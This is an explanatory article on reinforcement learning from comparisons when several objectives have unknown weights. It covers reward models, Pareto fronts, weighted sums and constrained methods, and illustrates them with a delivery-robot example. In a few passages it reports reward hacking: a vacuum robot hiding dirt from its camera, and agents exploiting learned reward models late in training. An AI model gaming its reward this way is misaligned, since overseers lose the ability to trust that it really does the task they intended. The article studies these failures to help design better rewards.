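# Reinforcement learning from preferences over several objectives when their weights are unknown

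## What is being learned when feedback is a comparison and there are several objectives?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. In the standard version, a designer writes a rule that gives the agent a numerical reward after each action, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns high rewards. Sometimes nobody can write this rule, because people recognise a well-driven corner or a helpful answer much more easily than they can score it. Researchers have dealt with this by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Other tasks have conflicting aims, such as speed and safety for a car or helpfulness and harmlessness for a chatbot, and nobody can say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Here researchers have given the agent a separate reward for each aim. Many real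 tasks have both problems, and then it is not obvious what a comparison between two pieces of behaviour teaches the agent about any single aim.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which in the standard case is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action it could take in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through while following its policy, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

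The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Most work gives later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Because chance affects both the environment and the policy, the goal of training is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many trajectories.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied sensible rewards. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) points out that the numbers can be arbitrary, citing an earlier study of medical treatment that scored a patient's death at −60. It also gives the example of robot soccer, where a corner is clearly worse than a goal and better than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017)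 lists the unknown trade-off between several numerical rewards among the main reasons reward design is hard. Another is that agents exploit loopholes, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. The survey and the field it covers propose asking for relative judgements instead of absolute ones.

### From comparisons to a policy

The version of this idea that most later work builds on dates from 2017 and comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It is a loop:

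1. The agent acts under its current policy and stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from these trajectories and shows each pair to a person as two short clips. The person marks one clip as better, declares a tie, or answers that the two cannot be compared.
3. The program fits a reward model to all the labels so far. The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to each combination of observation and action.
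4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible. The new policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new clips.

The steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it. The teacher is whoever answers the queries, and can be a person or a script with access to a true reward function. Researchers use a script to measure how well the loop recovers a known reward.

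Step 3 needs a link between numbers and choices, and nearly everyone takes it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first segment and R₂ the sum over the second. Then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Two segments with equal sums give a probability of one half. As the gap between the sums grows, the probability approaches one. Fitting then means adjusting the network until the probabilities agree as well as possible with the labels, and the usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss. For each pair it is

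loss = −μ₁ log P(first preferred) − μ₂ log P(second preferred),

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, and the other way round if the person chose the second. A tie sets both to one half. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the person in fact gave, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. One careless answer on an obvious pair could therefore distort the fit badly. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

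Their data excluded pairs that the person could not compare. This is harmless if the person was confused. But if the person hesitated because one clip was faster and the other safer, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) object in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that excluding the pair discards a sign that two aims conflict.

Only the difference R₁ − R₂ enters the formula, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the segments have equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by rescaling the predicted rewards to an average of zero. The size of the rewards also reflects how consistent the teacher is. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, multiplies the sums by a "rationality constant" before they enter the formula. When the constant is zero, the teacher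 answers at random, and as it grows, the teacher gets closer to always picking the segment with the higher sum. *B-Pref* also tested two leading algorithms with scripted teachers that had various human failings. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when some were wrong.

With one objective, the loop works and takes little human time. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, and the hired raters needed three to five seconds per pair. On simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 labels, and the results were less consistent. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function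 existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

Wirth and colleagues describe methods that don't use a reward model. Some fit a policy directly to the comparisons, and others learn only to predict which of two options the person would choose. When there are several objectives, a reward model has the advantage that its output can be split into parts.

### Several rewards at once

With several objectives, the agent receives a vector reward at each step, which is a list of numbers, one per objective. A policy's expected return is then also a list. Unlike single numbers, these lists can't always be ranked from worst to best, because one policy can be ahead on the first objective and behind on the second. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that we can't determine which policy is best without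 further information on how to rank the objectives.

The example throughout is a delivery robot with two objectives, speed and economy (how sparingly it uses its battery), and four policies to choose from. The first two columns of numbers show expected returns, and the last column shows the weighted sum, which is explained below.

| Policy | Speed | Economy | Worth with weight 0.6 on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
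| A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 6.0 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. (Some papers, including *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reserve "front" for the scores and call the set of policies the Pareto set.) None of the robot's four policies dominates another, so all four are on the front. For example, D is slower than A but more economical, and faster than B but less economical.

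That changes if the robot may pick a policy at random at the start of each delivery run. If it chooses A or B with equal probability, its average speed is 8.5 and its average economy is 4, both higher than D's. Any mixture of A and B that uses A between one third and two thirds of the time does at least as well as D on both objectives. D is therefore no longer on the Pareto front once mixtures are allowed, while A, B and C still are.

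Whether the mixture can replace D depends on whether the user cares about average results or single outcomes. An operator who sends out thousands of runs cares about the average, but a customer waiting for one parcel gets either A's run or B's, never the average of 8.5. Hayes and colleagues treat these as different problems. They add that randomising is sometimes unacceptable, since patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random.

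The most common way to turn a list of returns into a single number is the weighted sum, a form of scalarisation. It multiplies each objective's return by a weight and adds the results. The weights form a vector of non-negative numbers that add up to one. With weight 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on economy, A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. The last column of the table gives this sum for each policy, and B's is the highest. B is best for any weight on speed between one third and two thirds, while A is best above that range and C is best below it.

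D does not win at any weight, because some mixture of other policies beats it on every objective. The weighted sum of a mixture is the average of its ingredients' weighted sums (the coin toss between A and B is worth 6.7 at weight 0.6), so at every weight at least one ingredient scores at least as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than D. Hayes and colleagues report the matching general result that, when mixtures are available, the policies that win under some weighted sum are enough to construct the whole front. When mixtures are not available, a weighted sum can miss policies like D, which is one of several reasons why weights are awkward for a designer who has to choose them beforehand.

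### One comparison, two objectives

The two halves now fit together. Suppose a person whose own weight on speed is 0.6 watches one run under policy A and one under policy B, and suppose that each run scores exactly the policy's average. The usual assumption is that the person adds up the objectives silently and then answers as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, a method for learning from several teachers at once, state it in this form: each teacher has a weight vector, and the teacher's answers depend on the weighted sum of the rewards over the segment. The agent observes neither the rewards nor the sum. Here the sums are 6.4 for A and 7 for B, so

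P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) ≈ 0.65.

So this person will pick A about one time in three, even though B is better by their own standards. For a model that already has the right numbers, the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44, if the label is "B" and about 1.04 if it is "A". Over many labels the errors average out, and the model learns a gap of 0.6 between the two runs. With a rationality constant of ten, the same person would choose B more than 99 times in 100.

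The gap of 0.6 combines the differences in speed and economy. B is 3 points slower than A, which lowers its score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and 6 points more economical, which raises its score by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The labels depend only on this gap, so a single reward model trained on them can rank A and B correctly without containing anything that corresponds to speed or economy.

How much more the designer can learn from the labels depends on whether they can measure each objective. If meters on the robot record speed and economy, the designer can write the gap as −3w + 6(1 − w) = 0.6 and find that w is 0.6, provided that the teacher is as consistent as the formula assumes. Without meters, the designer can't solve for w, because the differences in speed and economy are also unknown. A person with weight 0.5 who felt the difference in speed as 4.8 points, where the first person felt 3, would give the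 same answers.

### Which part is unknown?

"The weights are unknown" can thus describe quite different situations, and a method made for one may be useless in another. It helps to sort the situations by what is unknown.

| Unknown | Taken as given | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A reward function for each objective | Meters record speed and battery use, but the operator cannot say how much each should count |
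| The objectives' reward functions | How many objectives there are, and sometimes the weights as well | "Considerate driving" matters, and people know it when they see it, but no meter records it |
| The thresholds | A measure for each objective, and which one to maximise | The robot should be as fast as possible with "acceptable" economy, and nobody has said what is acceptable |

When only the weights are unknown, the learner uses comparisons to estimate a few numbers, one fewer than there are objectives, so a modest number of well-chosen questions may be enough. Drago and colleagues call this the dual of their own problem, in which the learner must infer the objectives themselves from comparisons. Their problem is much harder because the learner must find a whole function for each objective. They assume it knows the number of objectives in advance. Adikari and colleagues also learn unknown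 reward functions, but they make the task easier by keeping a separate model for each teacher and, in their main experiments, by stating with each question the weighting the teacher should use to judge.

Missing thresholds arise when a designer turns some objectives into requirements instead of choosing weights for them. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (Durugkar, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. Its training process raises the weight of any requirement that the policy violates and lowers it once the policy complies. This removes the need to set weights by hand, but someone must still choose the level at which a requirement counts as met. In the robot's case, if economy must reach 5, the fastest single policy that qualifies is B. If 3 is enough, it is D, which no weighted sum would pick.

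### Three uses of the word "preference"

The word "preference" has different meanings in different papers, which can easily mislead a reader who moves between them. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, a preference is a label saying that one clip is better than another. In multi-objective reinforcement learning it is usually a weight vector, as in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where a space of weight vectors represents what different users might want. For Durugkar and colleagues, a preference is a function that measures how far a policy departs from some wish, such as staying close to a human demonstration. The function equals zero when the policy fully satisfies the wish, and training keeps it below a threshold.

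Even a single paper can use "preference" in more than one sense. Adikari and colleagues use "preference feedback" for labels and a teacher's "preference profile" for weights. Drago and colleagues noticed the problem and wrote "weight" where multi-objective papers normally use "preference". The terms "comparison", "weight vector" and "constraint" distinguish these senses.

### Two fields that met late

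The muddle arose because multi-objective decision-making and learning from comparisons developed separately, and each had a settled vocabulary before researchers combined them. Multi-objective work is older, with theory on decision processes from 1982 and on reinforcement learning with several criteria from 1998. Preference-based reinforcement learning took shape in papers from 2011 and 2012. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who were among its founders, noted in 2012 that an agent with several goals will produce trajectories that cannot be ranked against each other, and they allowed for such pairs in their definitions.

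Work that joins the two fields goes back at least to January 2017, when *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) showed how to translate problems from one into the other. Translating several objectives into comparisons is easy, because a trajectory can be defined as preferred when it dominates another. The reverse translation applies when a designer can rank outcomes but cannot attach numbers to them. For example, a failed delivery is worse than a late one, and a late one is worse than one on time. The designer can then count, for each policy, how many deliveries did not fail and how many were on time, and treat the two counts as two objectives.

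Over ten deliveries, a policy with one failure, four late arrivals and five on time scores (9, 5), where the first number counts deliveries that did not fail and the second counts those that were on time. A policy with two failures, four late arrivals and four on time scores (8, 4). The first policy dominates the second, so it is better under any reward numbers that rank on time above late and late above failed. A third policy that never fails but is late eight times scores (10, 2), and this ranking alone does not determine whether it is better than the first. The first policy is better only if the step in reward from late to on time is more than a third of the step from failed to late. These two steps act as the weights on the two counts, so a designer who began without reward numbers has a multi-objective problem with unknown weights.

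## Why is it hard to fix the weights in advance?

People usually set weights by guessing them, training the agent, watching what it does and guessing again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This method works well when small changes in a weight produce small, predictable changes in behaviour, but often they don't. The delivery robot's four policies show most of the reasons.

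### Weights depend on units

Suppose the robot's operator cares equally about speed and economy and sets both weights to 0.5. B then scores 7, and the other three policies tie at 5.5. A colleague then starts recording economy in units ten times larger, so the figures for A, B, C and D become 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.3. The robot has not changed, but under the same equal weights A scores 5.05, D 4.15, B 3.85 and C 1.0. Training now favours A, the least economical policy. For B to score highest again, the operator would have to set the weight on speed between 1/21 and 1/6.

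The operator could undo this particular change because the factor of ten is known, but real objectives often have no common unit. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the example of a vacuuming robot whose rewards combine square feet of clean floor, kilowatt-hours of energy and newtons of force on its joints. Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which the agent lands a small craft between two flags, has eight weights. According to Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, its default weights differ so much in size that giving every feature the same weight does not work. There is also no neutral starting value. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, subtract a penalty from the task reward and point out that a penalty coefficient of 1 is not inherently "balanced",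 since multiplying the reward and the coefficient by the same number leaves the best policies unchanged.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, designed an algorithm called MO-MPO to remove this dependence. It repeats three steps:

1. For each objective separately, the algorithm estimates the return Qₖ that each action would bring on objective k.
2. For each objective, it shifts the current policy's action probabilities towards the actions that objective favours. The new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times exp(Qₖ/ηₖ). The designer sets a limit εₖ on how far the probabilities may move, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and the algorithm works out the ηₖ that respects this limit.
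3. It trains one new policy to match the shifted probabilities of all the objectives as closely as it can.

An objective with a larger limit εₖ changes the policy more, so the ratios between the limits represent the objectives' relative importance. The units of the rewards cancel in step 2. If someone multiplies an objective's rewards by 20, Qₖ becomes 20 times larger, the algorithm makes ηₖ 20 times larger too, and the shifted probabilities don't change.

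The team tested this on a toy problem with three actions and two objectives, multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20. A version of the algorithm that used a weighted sum switched to the action with the highest reward for the first objective, even with a weight of 0.9 on the second. MO-MPO kept its earlier choices. In a harder task, a simulated humanoid had to run while saving energy. Increasing the energy penalty tenfold stopped the weighted-sum policies from running well, while MO-MPO's policies still ran.

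The designer still has to choose εₖ, the limit on how far each objective may change the policy. Knowing that a minute saved is worth 2 per cent of the battery does not tell the designer what value to choose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found their range of trade-offs by training a policy for each of many settings, and they list the amount of computation this requires as a limitation. They also considered the more familiar kind of constraint, which sets a minimum level of performance on an objective. They objected that the designer must know beforehand which levels are achievable, and that it is hard to say how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task that no robot has yet learned.

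### Small changes do nothing or everything

With the original units, B is the best policy at every speed weight between 1/3 and 2/3, so raising the weight from 0.40 to 0.65 doesn't change the choice. Raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 replaces B with A, and economy drops from 7 to 1. Each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against the weight. The best policy is the one with the highest line, so the choice can change only where two lines cross. An operator who wants a robot slightly faster than B can't get one by adjusting the weight.

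Wu and colleagues give an exact example with a single decision. One action earns no reward and incurs no penalty, and the other earns a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4, about 1.39. The second action is better if the penalty's coefficient is below 0.72, but above that value the agent gives up the whole reward. They also prove that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged if the coefficient times the largest total penalty the agent could ever incur is smaller than the gap between the best action and the runner-up in every state. A designer who has not yet solved the task rarely knows this gap.

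The jump can happen at a very small weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with a final goal, which matters in itself, and an intermediate goal, which matters only as a step towards it. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function also gives M/20 per step for waiting at the intermediate goal, an agent that maximizes average reward waits there forever.

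Jumps also make it easy to miss good policies. Deep Sea Treasure is a grid-world benchmark where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained weighted-sum policies on it at 101 evenly spaced weights and found eight of the ten policies on the front. They expected better-placed weights to find the other two, which suggests that those policies are best only in very narrow ranges of weights.

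The wide ranges between jumps can help a designer. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 policies for simulated human arms that point, track targets and press buttons. The penalty for muscular effort was often unnecessary, so its weight could be zero in those cases. Jumps are also less of a problem when policies form a continuum along a smoothly curved front, because the best policy then changes gradually with the weight. But the designer does not know the shape of the front before training, and exploring it is slow. Selder and colleagues report that testing one change to the reward for such a simulated arm can take 12 to 72 hours.

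### Policies that no weighted sum selects

No speed weight makes policy D the best, because D beats A only if the weight is below 1/2 and beats B only if it is above 4/5. Changing the units doesn't help, because it only changes the number assigned to each weighting. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe such policies as lying in concave regions of the front, where the front bends inwards between the neighbouring policies.

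An operator may still want D, for example because an economy of 3 is enough for the robot to finish its shift without recharging. Strict priorities cause a similar problem. A rule such as "compare policies on safety, and look at speed only if they tie" is a lexicographic ordering, and Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number cannot represent such an ordering in general.

Designers who want a strict rule often settle for a large penalty, but a valuable enough task can outweigh it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show this in *Alignment by Socialization*, using a model in which an agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule. The agent's probability of choosing the task depends on a weighted sum with fixed weights. As long as the task has any positive weight, making it more valuable pushes this probability towards one, even in situations where people never approve of breaking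 the rule. If the delivery robot loses 5 points for driving on the pavement, it will do so for a parcel worth 6. If the penalty is 50, it will do so for a parcel worth 51. Setting the task's weight to zero would prevent this, but the agent would then do worse wherever people want the task done.

### The useful weighting changes with training

The weights must teach the agent as well as express what someone wants, and the most useful weights for teaching can change while the person's wishes stay the same. Durugkar and colleagues give this as one reason for not fixing weights by hand. When their method adjusted the weights automatically on a task of swinging up a pendulum, the weight on copying a demonstrator's actions rose sharply early in training. Later, the weight on a second imitation signal overtook it. This signal came from a network trained to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's.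 The weight on keeping the policy random stayed at zero throughout. Because these weights respond to violated constraints, their movement shows that what the agent most needed correcting on changed, but it does not prove that they were the best possible weights at each moment.

Booth and colleagues found that the best reward function also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. They tested 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, and ranked them by how long the trained agents kept themselves fed. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function had an average score below 21,000 with γ = 0.99 and above 86,000 with γ = 0.8. These reward functions assigned numbers to four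 situations rather than weights to separate objectives, but a designer who tunes weights faces the same problem, because weights that worked for a colleague may have worked only with that colleague's settings.

When one of the rewards comes from a learned reward model, the length of training matters as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern: early in training, outputs with high predicted rewards really are better, but later the agent reaches unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. A weight that suits a short run can therefore be too high for a long one. (Later work tries to locate the proxy point, where this turn happens.)

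Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed that wrong weights alone can make the true reward fall. They trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards and measured the true reward separately. In the Atari game Riverraid, they set the penalty for jerky movement too low, and the true reward first rose and then fell as training continued. In their main experiments, they varied the size of the neural network instead. Three of the four wrong weightings did no harm, but the fourth, which penalized lane changes too little in a traffic simulation, made the true reward drop suddenly once the network was large enough. Wrong weights are thus often harmless, but a successful trial with a small network does not guarantee that they will be harmless with a larger one.

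### A policy trained for one weighting loses value under another

Even perfectly chosen weights suit only one user at one time. The economist Joshua Gans works out what this costs for language models. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model. Suppose each answer z has a quality on each of several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and training uses the weighted sum r(z). A standard version of the method also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

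(its probability before training) × exp(r(z)/λ),

where λ is the strength of that penalty. As λ shrinks, the trained model puts nearly all its probability on the single best answer for the training weights.

We can treat the robot's four policies as the answers. Suppose all four are equally likely before training, and training puts weight 0.6 on speed. With λ = 1, the trained system chooses B 50 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent, D 18 per cent and C 5 per cent. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B more than 99 per cent of the time. If a customer's weight on speed is 0.8, A is worth 8.2 to them and B only 7. A system that kept all four policies available and chose after learning this weight would deliver 8.2, whereas the system trained with λ = 0.1 would almost always deliver 7.

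Gans proves that such a gap, which the paper calls a "capability tax", always appears when λ is small enough, provided that the two weightings have different best answers. Gentler training, with a larger λ, makes recovery easier. If someone draws ten policies from the trained system and keeps the best one for the customer, A will be among the ten about 96% of the time with λ = 1 and about 2% of the time with λ = 0.1. Gans therefore recommends a larger λ when the objective may change and choosing afterwards is not feasible.

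Before training, the robot's system is worth only 6.25 on average to the new customer, so training on the wrong weighting still left this customer better off. The loss is only relative to an ideal system that knows the customer's weights and can search all the answers without using any time or computation. Gans accepts that training one weighting into the model can be the better choice when there is no time to generate and compare many candidates. Gans also proves that training never lowers the expected value if the objective is stable and the reward model is accurate. The case against fixing the weights is strongest when users differ and choosing late takes little time or computation.

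### How well do people tune rewards by hand?

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, about an hour to design rewards and train an agent in the food-and-water world. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its task was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Just over half (53 per cent) submitted rewards whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the world.

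The usual cause was that the agent adds up rewards over time, while most participants made the reasonable-looking choice to rate how good each situation was in itself. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever. Participants also discarded good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better under at least one standard algorithm.

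More recent work has tested whether a score can help people design reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between finished reward functions, with and without a score for how well each function matched another person's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues then used this score in a more realistic task, in which 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander themselves. The score ranged from −1 to 1 and measured how well a participant's weights reproduced an expert's earlier choices between pairs of landings. All participants could see how their weights ranked each pair, but only six saw the score.

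| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landings on the pad by the trained agents | 20% | 63% |

The difference was statistically significant, but there were too few people to estimate the size of the benefit well. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the first group's average and spread. Even with the score, people needed dozens of adjustments, and Muslimani and colleagues concluded that learning the reward directly from the comparisons would be better.

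Designers can narrow the choice of weights before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models that search for information before they answer, and adds a bonus for finding relevant material to the reward for a correct answer. The reward and the bonus both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a coefficient of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. To choose this coefficient, the researchers applied several values to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each one reversed the ranking of two attempts at the same question. This takes much less computation than training a model for every candidate value. But someone still has to decide whether an answer that scores 0.5 with a full bonus should beat one that scores 0.7 with none, as it does with this coefficient.

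### Is one number enough?

All these difficulties come from combining several aims into one number, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw in the approach or only an inconvenience. One side builds on the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. The lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) credit this hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further and proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that one number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

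Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. An agent that learns about each entry separately can adapt quickly when the weights change, but an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so. They also object that weighted combinations leave out policies such as D. They agree that some abilities, including imitation, need only one reward.

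The objection about D rules out the weighted sum, but not every possible single reward. An engineer could give the robot one point whenever it does what D would do, and D would then be the best policy. But the engineer would already need to know D, and know that it is the policy the operator wants. Vamplew and colleagues also note that even if some single reward would produce the right behaviour, it doesn't follow that anyone can construct it. In their example, we may describe everything a squirrel does as maximizing "survival", but this doesn't help an engineer write a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

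Even if Silver and colleagues are right that a suitable reward exists for any intelligent behaviour, that does not help the designer of the delivery robot find it. Vamplew and colleagues add that the engineers who write the reward are often not entitled to decide the trade-off. They suggest keeping the objectives separate so that the people who are entitled to decide can see the available trade-offs and revise their choice when the results are not what they wanted.

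## How does a preference become a constraint?

An operator may know how much economy is enough without knowing how many points of speed a point of economy is worth. Suppose the delivery robot needs an economy score of at least 4 to finish its shift on one charge. Durugkar and colleagues designed Multi-Preference Actor Critic (M-PAC) for preferences stated as limits like this one. The designer sets a limit for each preference, and training finds the weights.

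### From a weighted loss to a constrained one

M-PAC represents each preference k as a function cₖ(π) that measures how far a policy π violates the preference, with zero meaning full satisfaction. The robot's best possible economy is 10, so the violation for economy could be 10 minus the policy's economy, which gives 9 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. In general, cₖ(π) is the average of a quantity dₖ(π, s, a) over the states s and actions a that the policy produces, so the program can estimate cₖ(π) from ordinary experience.

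The usual approach adds these violations to the training loss with fixed weights:

loss = average of [ −Adv(s, a) + Σₖ λₖ dₖ(π, s, a) ]

Adv(s, a) is the advantage, which measures how much better action a is than what the policy would do on average in state s. The designer must choose every λₖ by hand, with all the difficulties that involves. M-PAC instead poses a different problem:

maximize the expected return, subject to cₖ(π) ≤ lₖ for every k

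Here lₖ is the threshold. For the robot, a violation of at most 6 means an economy of at least 4. To train a neural network on this problem, Durugkar and colleagues move the constraints back into the loss, in a form known as the Lagrangian:

minimum over π, maximum over λ ≥ 0, of the average of [ −Adv(s, a) + Σₖ λₖ (dₖ(π, s, a) − lₖ) ]

This is the same problem because the multipliers are chosen to make each policy's loss as large as possible. If a policy exceeds a threshold, raising that constraint's multiplier raises the loss without limit. If it stays within every threshold, the constraint terms can't increase the loss, so the loss is largest when all multipliers are zero and only the reward counts. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the thresholds.

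The new loss differs from the old one only by the terms λₖlₖ, which don't depend on the policy. For given multipliers, the policy update is therefore the same as with fixed weights, but the multipliers are now updated too. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) treat a fixed weight as the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero.

### One update of each

Suppose the robot's policy chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Its speed is then 7 + 3p and its economy is 7 − 6p. With a required economy of 4, the loss is

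−(7 + 3p) + λ(4 − (7 − 6p)) = −7 − 3p + λ(6p − 3)

Let p be 0.9 and λ be 0.2. Economy is 1.6, which is 2.4 short of the requirement.

1. **Policy.** The slope of the loss with respect to p is −3 + 6λ = −1.8, so a larger p lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, p rises from 0.9 to 0.918.
2. **Multiplier.** The new λ is the old λ plus a step size times the shortfall, or zero if that sum is negative. With a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.12, to 0.32.

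The policy update made the violation slightly worse, because at λ = 0.2 the extra speed still outweighs the lost economy. But λ keeps rising while economy is below 4. Once λ passes 0.5, the slope changes sign and p starts to fall. When economy is above 4, the shortfall is negative and λ falls. If the policy would meet a requirement anyway, the multiplier falls to zero and the requirement doesn't affect training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation".

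The multipliers in M-PAC start at zero and change slowly. With the published step size of 0.0001, exceeding a constraint's threshold by 0.1 raises its multiplier by only 0.01 over a thousand updates. The policy can therefore violate a constraint for a long time before the penalty becomes noticeable.

### Which multiplier belongs to which threshold?

For a given λ, the policy trains on a reward equal to speed plus λ times economy. A scores 10 + λ, B scores 7 + 7λ and C scores 1 + 10λ. A scores highest when λ is below 0.5, B when λ is between 0.5 and 2, and C when λ is above 2.

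If the robot may choose a policy at random for each run, as in the earlier examples, the best behaviour for each threshold is as follows.

| Required economy | Best behaviour | Speed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always A | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | A half the time, B half | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | A one sixth of the time, B five sixths | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | B two thirds of the time, C one third | 5 | 2 |
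| Above 10 | None qualifies | – | Grows without limit |

The multiplier is the amount of speed the robot loses for each extra point of economy. For thresholds strictly between 1 and 7, the robot gains each extra point by switching from A to B in another sixth of its runs. This lowers its speed by half a point, so the multiplier is 0.5. For thresholds strictly between 7 and 10, it must switch from B to C in another third of its runs, which lowers its speed by 2 points, so the multiplier is 2. At exactly 7, the robot always uses B, and any multiplier from 0.5 to 2 fits.

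Dividing by 1 + λ turns a multiplier λ into a weight vector. A multiplier of 0.5 gives a weight of 2/3 on speed and 1/3 on economy, the weights at which A and B tie. An operator who requires an economy of 2 and one who requires 6 both end up with these weights, but their robots have speeds of 9.5 and 7.5. An operator's requirement therefore can't be inferred from the learned weights, and copying them into a fixed weighted sum would not reproduce the behaviour.

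Thresholds solve the problem of units. If we record economy in units ten times larger, the requirement of 4 becomes 0.4 and the multiplier becomes 5, but the best behaviour stays the same. Training slows if the step size stays the same, because the measured shortfalls are ten times smaller and the multiplier has to climb ten times as far. Ramirez and colleagues make the general point that a step size affects how well training solves the problem, while a fixed weight is part of the problem's definition.

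Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classification task, where a model had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed weights brought the average within a percentage point of 70, while 15 of the step sizes did. The model trained with a multiplier had an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the model trained with the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight. They recommend constraints only for requirements that are not negotiable. For softer preferences they consider a penalty more natural, because the designer may not want a sharp threshold.

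### Constrained Markov decision processes

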